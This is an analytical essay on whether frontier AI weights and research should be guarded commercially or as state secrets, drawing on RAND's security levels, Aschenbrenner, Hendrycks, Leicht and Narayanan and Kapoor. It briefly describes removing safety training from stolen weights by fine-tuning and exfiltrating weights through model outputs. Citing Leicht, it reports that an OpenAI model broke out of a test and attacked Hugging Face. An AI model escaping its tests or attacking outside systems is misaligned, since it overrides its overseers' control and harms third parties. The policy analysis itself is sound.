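# Guarding advanced AI as a military technology: is commercial security enough for frontier model weights and research?

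## What there is to steal, and the two ways of guarding it

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best in existence at the time. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, build nearly all of them and guard them roughly as a well-run software firm guards its source code. People disagree about whether this is enough. Some hold that a technology of such strategic importance needs the secrecy, vetting and physical protection that states give to nuclear weapons. Others regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and expect military-style secrecy to impose heavy burdens and protect little. Both camps speak of "securing AI", but an AI company has two things worth stealing, the file containing a model's weights and a body of know-how, and they need different kinds of protection.

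### The file

A frontier AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the model produces the right outputs. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means using them in a long series of calculations on a user's input.

The size of the file depends on the number of parameters and the storage each one takes. A trillion parameters at one byte each make about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. Companies rarely publish such figures for their closed models, but the arithmetic is easy to check on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 758 gigabytes for a model of 375 billion parameters, or about two bytes each. Many developers store parameters less precisely to save memory. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model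 Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) gives 689 gigabytes for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters at about one byte each, and 595 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, which has just over a trillion at little more than half a byte each.

The file is valuable because finding the numbers in it took so much money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of that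 spending, at least for that one model.

The thief also escapes the safeguards a company can apply when it sells access to a closed model, such as screening requests on its own servers, watching for suspicious accounts and cutting them off. The stolen model keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but a short round of further training on harmful examples can undo the habit, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain of open-weight models in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They expect stolen weights to carry the same risks, possibly without any of the mitigations, and in the hands of people who have no reputation or legal standing to lose. The thief could also pass the stripped model on to others (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026), and no one could then recall it.

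The thief still needs chips to run the model, software to run it with, and people who know how to use both. How much is needed depends on the size of the model and its intended use. The hospital in Sapporo that Enda and colleagues describe runs the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on a single server with eight Nvidia chips, using publicly available serving software, and the machine handles 16 requests at once. A criminal group could manage that, as could a state. Larger models need more hardware. In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) simulate running the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, whose weights come to about 1,560 gigabytes, on 32 chips. A stolen model may also lack the code and documentation that come with an open one, though RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) from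 the structure of the weights. A rack of equipment is enough to run a handful of copies for hacking or weapons research, but a thief who wants to serve a national economy, or to run thousands of copies as automated researchers, must already have data centres or find access to them.

The size of model weights gives the defender an advantage, because a terabyte takes time to move. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If hardware caps the outgoing line at one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months, and somebody may notice it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly over whether companies could work under such caps, but nobody doubted that weights can be kept in one place and monitored, and their copies counted.

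### The know-how

None of this holds for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by a second RAND team, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, often at low cost, and still others make the finished model run faster or reason better. Together they matter a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months through better methods alone.

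An insight can be as long as tens of thousands of lines of code or as short as a sentence. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, is compact enough that participants in RAND's workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight's value doesn't depend on its size, so a cap on outgoing data is useless for protecting the most valuable ones. Insights are also spread across code, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with them, and those people change jobs. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the earlier list of ways to steal weights, they had to add former employees, colleagues who talk too freely, and strangers who read a laptop screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts worried more about human sources than about any other kind of threat.

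Stolen weights can be used at once, but they are a single model that newer ones soon overtake. An insight is worth nothing to a thief without chips, data and engineers, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it trains from then on. Epoch AI's figures support this. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Insights are therefore more valuable to a rival state with a serious AI industry, while almost everyone else would gain more from weights. Rivals can also get an insight without stealing it, by deducing it from the model's visible behaviour or thinking of it themselves, so the head start it gives may last years or only weeks.

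### Commercial security and national-security handling

Commercial security means the protection a well-run technology company gives its valuable assets, without state secrecy, state vetting or state facilities. Typically, engineers sign in with a password and a physical key, and get only the permissions their jobs require. The weights stay encrypted on servers, never on laptops, and a separate system holds the decryption keys. The company logs every access to the weights and uses software to monitor the network for unusual traffic. Outside firms audit the defences and try to break in, and the company pays strangers who report flaws. Most of these measures would be familiar to a bank's security staff, and RAND's 2024 report lists all of them under its two lowest levels of protection.

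National-security handling starts with classification, which is a legal act. In the United States, an official classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure would do to the country. Only people with a clearance may then see it, and they get one only after government investigators have looked into their finances, criminal records and foreign contacts. They must also have a "need to know", and agencies divide their most sensitive programmes into compartments so that few people see the whole. The work takes place in a SCIF, a room or building constructed to government rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence, where staff leave their phones outside. The most serious matters require two-person integrity, a rule that no one may perform a sensitive act, or be near a sensitive asset, alone.

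Criminal law backs all of this. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, but a company may publish its own trade secrets whenever it likes. The state decides whether classified information can be published, and a scientist who discloses classified work risks prison even if the idea was their own.

The two regimes partly overlap. A company can require two people to approve access to its weights, or divide its research by need to know, without asking any government. RAND's middle levels draw on standards that the US government writes for its contractors and cloud providers. But only a state can supply clearance investigations, criminal penalties for disclosure, and classified intelligence about who is planning to attack the company.

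### RAND's scale

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the terms people now use in this debate. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker each should stop. It describes the attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The measures it lists for each level are estimates of what stopping that attacker takes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
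|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised crime, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
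| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The steps between security levels are uneven. From SL2 to SL3, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, and the threats expand to include insiders, people with legitimate access who may be planted, bribed, coerced or disaffected. A company at SL2 may have excellent defences against outsiders and still lose its weights and research to one disaffected researcher. The budget grows a hundredfold again from SL4 to SL5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while SL5-type operations are limited to the few that a state cares about most.

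The claims about protection also become weaker at the higher levels. A system at SL1 or SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of them, and it wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve that level. The scale is based on published evidence of past attacks and interviews with some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore less definite than a claim to have reached SL2, because it depends much more on which expert one asks.

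Even so, the scale is still the common yardstick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and levels unchanged in July 2026 and added a matching scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name from the top level. It calls for keeping weights in isolated enclaves, with guarded channels for code and model queries and a limit on how fast data may leave over the network. According to the RAND teams' descriptions, companies can keep their familiar ways of working up to about the third level. Above that, security measures begin to restrict where people work, whom they may talk to and what they may carry, and the companies probably need the state's help.

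### Three questions in one

People who argue about guarding AI "like a military technology" tend to answer three questions together: how strong the protection should be, who should pay for it and enforce it, and whether the research should be secret. A wartime weapons programme settles all three at once, which may be why people make the comparison so readily. But a person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others.

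RAND's scale helps with the question of how strong security should be, but it answers only part of that question. A company can use it to estimate what stopping a given attacker would take. Whether the model is worth that effort depends on what the model can do and how soon others will have one as capable.

A company that loses its weights loses its lead over competitors, so it will spend money to protect them. But the harm that others might do with a stripped copy falls mostly on the public, and Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. A sensible company may therefore buy less security than its country would want. There are remedies other than nationalisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to report their protections to the government, and expects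 them to need advice from intelligence agencies at the upper end of the scale. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, suggested rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given security level.

Secrecy is a separate choice from strength of security, since a company can protect its weights heavily and still publish its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a mixed policy as reasonable, such as SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights, but they decline to say which ideas should be secret. Securing a file burdens the people and systems that handle it, while keeping ideas secret restricts the daily conversation of a whole research staff. Even Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 within three years, warned in a talk that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry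 and that the compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce its productivity too much.

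## The argument for guarding AI as a state secret

Some people answer all three questions together. They want the strongest protection anyone can build, they want the state to enforce it, and they want researchers to keep their ideas secret. Their argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. Rival states will therefore try harder to steal it than to steal anything else.
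3. A stolen copy erases the leader's advantage and puts dangerous abilities in unsafe hands.
4. Private companies cannot stop a determined state.
5. So the companies need the state's own methods: clearances, secrecy laws, guarded sites and the help of intelligence agencies.

The fifth step follows only if the state's methods would work and their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. People who accept the first four premises disagree about this, and so recommend quite different policies.

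### Aschenbrenner's lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding AI as a state secret in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He opens by comparing AI research to work on nuclear fission in 1939, when physicists quarrelled over whether to publish their results. He thought companies might build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) by about 2027, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, soon afterwards. He complained that these companies had the security of a startup.

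He named two assets, the weights and the algorithmic insights, which he called algorithmic secrets. He thought a thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would not have gained much. He worried most about the theft of a future model that could do AI research by itself. A country that stole such a model could use thousands of copies to build better ones, and might catch up even from far behind. Both sides would then race, and neither would feel able to stop for safety checks. He wanted work on weight security to start at once because it requires new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take years.

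He argued that the secrets needed protection even sooner, partly because of how much computing power they save. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, close to the rate in the years to 2023, when the requirement halved every eight months. At his estimated rate, a rival using two-year-old methods needs ten times the computing power to build the same model, and one using four-year-old methods needs a hundred times. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, which a leak of one year's methods would cancel.

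The other part concerns timing. AI companies were running short of text to train on, and Aschenbrenner believed they were then inventing the next methods, from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to synthetic data. In his view, a rival without those ideas would be stuck, however many chips it bought. Nobody can take back an idea once it has leaked, and he predicted that without better security, the United States would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

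Thousands of people had access to these secrets, but he thought companies could still defend them. Perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, and the company can vet, separate and closely watch them. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe it out. The example is odd, since those firms protect their secrets without clearances or secrecy laws, but presumably no foreign intelligence service has made them its first priority.

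Aschenbrenner wanted to proceed in two stages. Companies should first copy the habits of secretive hedge funds, which he thought would hold off ordinary economic espionage. As China's efforts grew, they should move to much harsher measures with the government's help:

- data centres with no network connection to the outside and the physical security of the best-guarded military bases, for running models as well as training them
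- new forms of hardware encryption, and close scrutiny of the whole chip supply chain
- SCIFs as the workplace for all research staff
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- rigid division of information, and approval from several people before any code runs
- strict limits on outside software, and repeated break-in attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service

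The first item on this list would change the industry most, because a truly air-gapped data centre cannot serve customers over the internet, which is how AI companies earn their money. Aschenbrenner included the machines that run models because he expected automated researchers to run on them, and a thief could steal the weights from those machines just as easily. His list suits a country that uses its best models mainly for its own research and defence, but a company that sells access to the same models could adopt only some of it.

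He thought only a government had the powers and expertise to do the rest. One unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its top priority, and that reducing the probability below 10% would take something like a government project.

He answered the complaint that these measures would slow American research by saying that the slowdown is a collective problem. A company that alone accepts a 10 per cent slowdown falls behind its competitors, but if they all accept it, the country keeps 90 per cent of its progress as a lead over China instead of none. That comparison favours his side too much, because it assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them, and it leaves out what Chinese researchers discover themselves. He made a better argument when he said that a government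 that one day panics will impose the same measures overnight, and that companies that have introduced them gradually will suffer less.

### Two later versions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company with a new defence contract. They accept that AI will decide the balance of power, but they consider it implausible that security could stop a superpower. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so a serious attempt to shut Beijing out would mean excluding some of the people who make the companies good. They also think the attempt would raise the risk of escalation.

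So they set a lower target. Their measures, addressed to companies, governments and treaty negotiators, should keep weights away from terrorists and from insiders who would leak them out of conviction. That is closer to SL3 than to SL5 on RAND's scale. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organisation, used stronger language, telling readers to safeguard weights "like classified intelligence". That wording is confusing, because the plan gives up on stopping the best foreign intelligence services.

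Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence against rival powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first by covert cyberattack and in the extreme by strikes on its data centres. This deterrence works better when each side can see roughly what the other is building. If a project is so secret that no spy can look inside, its rivals may assume the worst and attack early. Aschenbrenner thinks good security protects an American lead, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let anyone keep a decisive one. Their plan also has a gap, because sabotage is a threat against a large project at a known site, and a rival that has copied the weights may run them somewhere nobody has found.

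The most recent and most conventional of the three statements is Foreign Affairs' *America's Endangered AI* (2026), by the researcher Fred Heiding and the former US National Cyber Director Chris Inglis. They argue from the record of Chinese industrial espionage, citing a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents between 1995 and 2024, and stress that American defences failed in every one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a catalogue of thefts leaves out the attempts that failed. Some of the cases are still serious on their own. In 2011 the Chinese firm Sinovel stole the control software for American Superconductor's wind turbines, which cost the American company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and share value. Sinovel later sold turbines containing the stolen software in the United States.

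Heiding and Inglis group their remedies under chips, wires and humans. Chipmakers should be able to verify where their restricted chips are. Companies should monitor what leaves their data centres, including the model's answers, since a thief might hide pieces of the weights in them. To catch this, a company can rerun a small sample of requests on a separate, trusted machine and flag any answer that differs from the expected one. No employee should be able to access or remove the most important weights alone.

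Heiding and Inglis use much of Aschenbrenner's description of the threat, but their proposal is closer to bank regulation than to a government-run project like Los Alamos. They want the government to make a single set of minimum controls binding, as it does in nuclear security, and to treat large-scale AI theft as a strategic attack that it may answer with sanctions, prosecutions or cyber operations. They warn against central control, and would instead place officials inside the companies, share incident reports and reduce the legal liability of firms that comply.

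### How the premises have aged

The first premise has gained support, mostly from evidence about hacking. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (Leicht, 2025) looked for signs that the US military cared about frontier models and found a few contracts that made up a tiny part of the defence budget. It judged the models' military value small compared with their economic effects, but that judgement soon became outdated. By June 2026 Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that US officials revealed in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had each developed software that could break certain encryption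 standards. A state would badly want both abilities, but the argument still relies on a forecast about superintelligence to claim that they decide who holds power.

The evidence on the second premise is strong, but it only partly supports guarding AI as a state secret. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese efforts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. So rivals do want what the American companies have, but they have found a way to get part of it from the models' outputs. Clearances and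 SCIFs would do nothing to prevent this as long as the companies sell access.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet grasp what AGI would mean and was holding back its most extreme methods. He was therefore predicting an all-out theft campaign, and the warnings about distillation don't show that one has begun.

The third premise contains two claims. The claim that a stolen copy erases a lead is weaker than it was, because much of the American lead is in hardware. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that US firms have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Aschenbrenner had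 ranked secrets far above chips, but Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips the most significant factor that America can control.

A rough calculation helps compare the two rankings. By Kahl's shares, the American side has seven times China's computing power. If its methods were also ten times as efficient, its effective advantage would be seventy to one. A complete leak of the methods would reduce that to seven to one. This would be a very large loss, but China would still be well behind in the number of automated researchers it could run. Aschenbrenner's answer was that China might build more computing capacity than the United States because it can construct power stations faster, but the chip figures so far suggest that it is not doing so.

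His forecast can also be checked, because its 24 months ran out in June 2026. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier, as he expected if the secrets leaked, but that doesn't show he was right about the cause. The House Homeland Security Committee instead blames extraction, and Anthropic, according to The Decoder, blames distillation together with smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. Both have reasons to play down a third possible explanation, the skill of Chinese engineers. Spies may also have stolen algorithmic secrets, and a successful theft of that kind could leave no public trace.

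The length of the lead matters for his safety argument too. He hoped that good security would preserve a lead of one or two years, which the leader could use to make superintelligence safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this work will take many years and that the US lead over China is far shorter. If Lifland is right, securing the labs can't provide enough time by itself, and the two countries will need an agreement.

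The claim about unsafe hands is stronger. It doesn't depend on superintelligence or a national fleet of chips, since one server can run a stripped copy of a large model. It is also the claim on which Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks agree. It makes a good case for defences that stop criminals, terrorists and disaffected employees, but a weaker one for making every researcher work in a SCIF.

The fourth premise accurately describes the present. Mehta cites a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third level. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they had not fully reached even that level. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival company's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*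 (2026).

The argument assumes that companies *cannot* stop a state, but these reports show only that they don't. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Rosen's list of missing measures includes isolated networks, a better-controlled supply chain and tighter limits on what staff can see. A company can buy or impose all of these without a clearance system. She looks to the government for classified threat assessments.

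Companies do not always put speed first, contrary to Aschenbrenner's claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is a modest delay by one company. The stronger claim, that no private effort could ever be enough, still rests on expert judgement, as it did in 2024, and the experts disagree about the top of RAND's scale.

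Aschenbrenner's list of what spies have achieved includes infiltrating an air-gapped atomic weapons programme and stealing 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Those are failures of the same methods he recommends. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect but replies that nobody else has the authority or the expertise. That may well be true, but it only supports the claim that state methods are necessary, and he also has to show that they are sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues considered the same problem and concluded that state methods would not be sufficient against a superpower.

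### Does predicting secrecy bring on an arms race?

A different objection applies even if the threat is real. In March 2025, Leicht argued that people were predicting the securitisation of AI so confidently that they might bring it about. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about a technology from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security apparatus. It comes in degrees, with the Manhattan Project at one end and consumer electronics near the other.

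He thought several groups had something to gain from the prediction. Leading AI companies would be safer from new competitors, who could not afford government-grade security. Defence contractors would get contracts. Safety advocates had found that Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product might agree to control a strategic weapon. Once such people announce that the state will step in, everyone else prepares for it. Researchers rewrite their proposals in the language of security, funding follows, and officials end up with a policy that treats AI as a security matter, though nobody has properly argued for it.

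Leicht feared the results at home and abroad. At home, officials could dismiss outside critics for not having seen the secret evidence, and would probably never give the powers back. Abroad, a commercial contest would become a military one. A country that expected to lose access to the best AI might go to war before its rival's advantage became decisive, and developers in a military race would cut corners on safety.

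Some later events fit this. Chatham House (2026) warned that the merging of AI firms with defence establishments could increase distrust between states and speed their separation into rival blocs. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), a report for a technology news site, said that in July 2026 Beijing was considering such a law and that officials had met the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance about locking down access to their models. This looks like imitation of Washington, but the meetings came days after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed people who defend computer networks. Chinese officials may have been reacting to what the model could do, in which case they would have acted much the same without any American essay about secrecy.

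Aschenbrenner, who wrote before Leicht, has a reply to this objection. He expects governments to race as soon as they understand what AI can do, whatever anyone says beforehand. In his view, security then affects how close the race is, and a gap of one or two months is far more dangerous than a gap of a year or two. This reply again depends on the leader having a large lead. If the gap is already short, stronger security may give a rival a new reason for suspicion without giving the leader much more time.

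Avoiding the language of secrecy may not calm a rival either. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). This reaction suggests that American writers have little control over how Beijing interprets them. A government's actions probably matter more than its language. It can guard its weights closely and still tell a rival which large projects it is running, and Lifland's proposal to pause research and then negotiate depends on that sort of openness.

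Leicht has since changed his position considerably. In *Locked Down*, written before the 2026 American midterm elections, he says of securitisation that "this will happen" and calls the case for it too strong on the substance to oppose directly. He cites an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and officials with no interest in AI theory who had begun to worry about banks. On his account, frightening events moved the government more than prophecies did, which weakens his earlier objection.

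He still stands by the argument about power. He argues that once officials classify the important facts about AI, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make decisions, and each new decision adds to what only they know. He would rather have Congress legislate quickly, keep civilian agencies involved and give outside evaluators a formal role. He would also accept more misuse and more hostile distillation in return for wider access to the best models.

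## The argument for treating AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already developed a theory that supports the trade Leicht would accept. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They want governments to prepare society for the spread of powerful AI, a strategy they call resilience. They reject nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands.

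### What "normal" means

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it will change the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, however fast the models improve. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean weak or harmless. After someone invents a method, such as the large language model, companies have to turn it into products, and customers have to rearrange their work around those products. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still not shown up in the productivity figures, because factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too. They cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it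 was used in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Many readers read a stronger claim into the word "normal". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that the thesis is an account of how a technology comes to affect society, not a way of sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The pair think most people already accept this account. A sympathetic critic in Prospect still disliked the word, because it suggests that AI systems behave in ways people understand.

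The 2025 essay leaves out much of what worries Aschenbrenner. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis, so they don't address his claim that AI will determine which countries hold military power. They also expect the risks to arise mainly when people use AI, and pay less attention to models still under development. Aschenbrenner, however, most fears losing an unreleased model on a company's own servers.

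Slow adoption also doesn't protect society from someone who steals a model. A hospital may need ten years to make good use of AI, but a criminal with a stolen model doesn't have to reorganise anything before using it to attack the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and their argument about misuse depends instead on how well society prepares and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability (the offence-defence balance).

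### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean measures such as export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models, and bans on releasing open weights. They grant that if AI were going to become superintelligent, such measures would be appealing and possibly necessary, because a government can watch a handful of companies.

"AI as Normal Technology" first objects that nonproliferation puts a single barrier between a dangerous ability and the people who would misuse it. If someone leaks the weights, or a rival learns to train an equally capable model, there may be few other protections, because relying on the barrier gave everyone a reason to neglect them.

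They also expect attempts to limit who can build advanced models to fail. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods in full, and a state can easily afford to train a leading model. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. Inspectors can watch the data centres where companies train models today, but that becomes impractical as training gets cheaper and possible in more places. A government must therefore keep adding restrictions to keep the same degree of control.

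The restrictions themselves do harm. They leave fewer companies in the market, so more products run on the same few models, and a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The restrictions also shift power over the technology from users to developers and governments, and only researchers at the few remaining companies have the deep access that safety research needs.

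Finally, they think defences work better close to the target. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to trick an employee into giving up a password. The request can look like ordinary marketing, because the evidence of a crime lies in what the criminal does with the email afterwards. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever wrote the message. Similarly, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer had help from AI, so all these defences remain useful after a leak.

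The point about concentration counts against licences and bans, but a company that protects its own model weights doesn't reduce the number of AI companies. Security could have that effect if the government required measures that only the richest companies could afford.

The claim that capability spreads anyway is partly circular. To the extent that Chinese developers made their progress by extracting capabilities from American models, as the House committees found, capability spread because the companies failed to prevent it, which does not prove that prevention is pointless. But no security measure at OpenAI or Anthropic would stop capability from spreading through independent discovery, published research or the legal release of open weights.

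Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by how well each would work if they are wrong about AI. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks and help for defenders who want to adopt AI would be useful in any future. They also favour open model releases and a variety of competing regulators, but concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

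### What makes an intervention extraordinary

The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but wondered what would follow if it was wrong. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) contrasts it with the forecast that AI will soon build better AI, which might give the first country to do so a lasting advantage in global power. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers can surprise even its developers and that the government must therefore stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

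Thompson didn't define "extraordinary" government action, so Kapoor and Narayanan supplied three criteria:

- The measure is precautionary. It restricts people because of harms that officials expect, without evidence that those harms have occurred, and all the more so where a milder remedy exists.
- It burdens people who don't cause the harm, as when a government limits what a toolmaker may sell because criminals might misuse the tool.
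- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure can meet these criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and the more it does, the stronger the justification it needs.

The criteria separate the proposals for guarding AI labs quite well. Aschenbrenner's lockdown is precautionary, since it responds to a theft campaign that he was still predicting, and it burdens thousands of people who have stolen nothing. Heiding and Inglis's binding minimum controls are much less extraordinary, because Chinese industrial espionage is well documented and the burden would fall on the companies whose carelessness would let a thief in. Either would become more extraordinary if a president imposed it by decree.

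Most of the reply to Thompson is about what it would take to keep advanced AI in few hands. To do this with nuclear weapons, states needed a treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think this was enforceable only because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no comparable ingredient in AI, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that still wanted to limit access would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable closed ones. They fear it would end up controlling what researchers may publish, and they ask supporters of such limits to say where they would stop.

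They support this fear with the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law, covering only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions. The example shows how far a frightened legislator may go, but it is weak evidence that one restriction leads to another, because the ordinary legislative process narrowed her proposal.

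Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They call American export controls on chips a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They also have little objection to voluntary testing before release, because it can give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience works is cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their products automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They still became mainly a defensive tool, partly because a company can examine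 its own software more deeply than an outsider can. But the shift to better security was painful. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect that with AI, schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. Congress must vote money, agencies must cooperate, and many hospitals, utilities and local offices must act. They think the US federal government is bad at such work, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This explains the appeal of nonproliferation, but it is also a serious objection to resilience, since a plan that the government can't carry out protects nobody. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, found that policy responses have similarly lagged behind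 the spread of open-source AI among malicious groups.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

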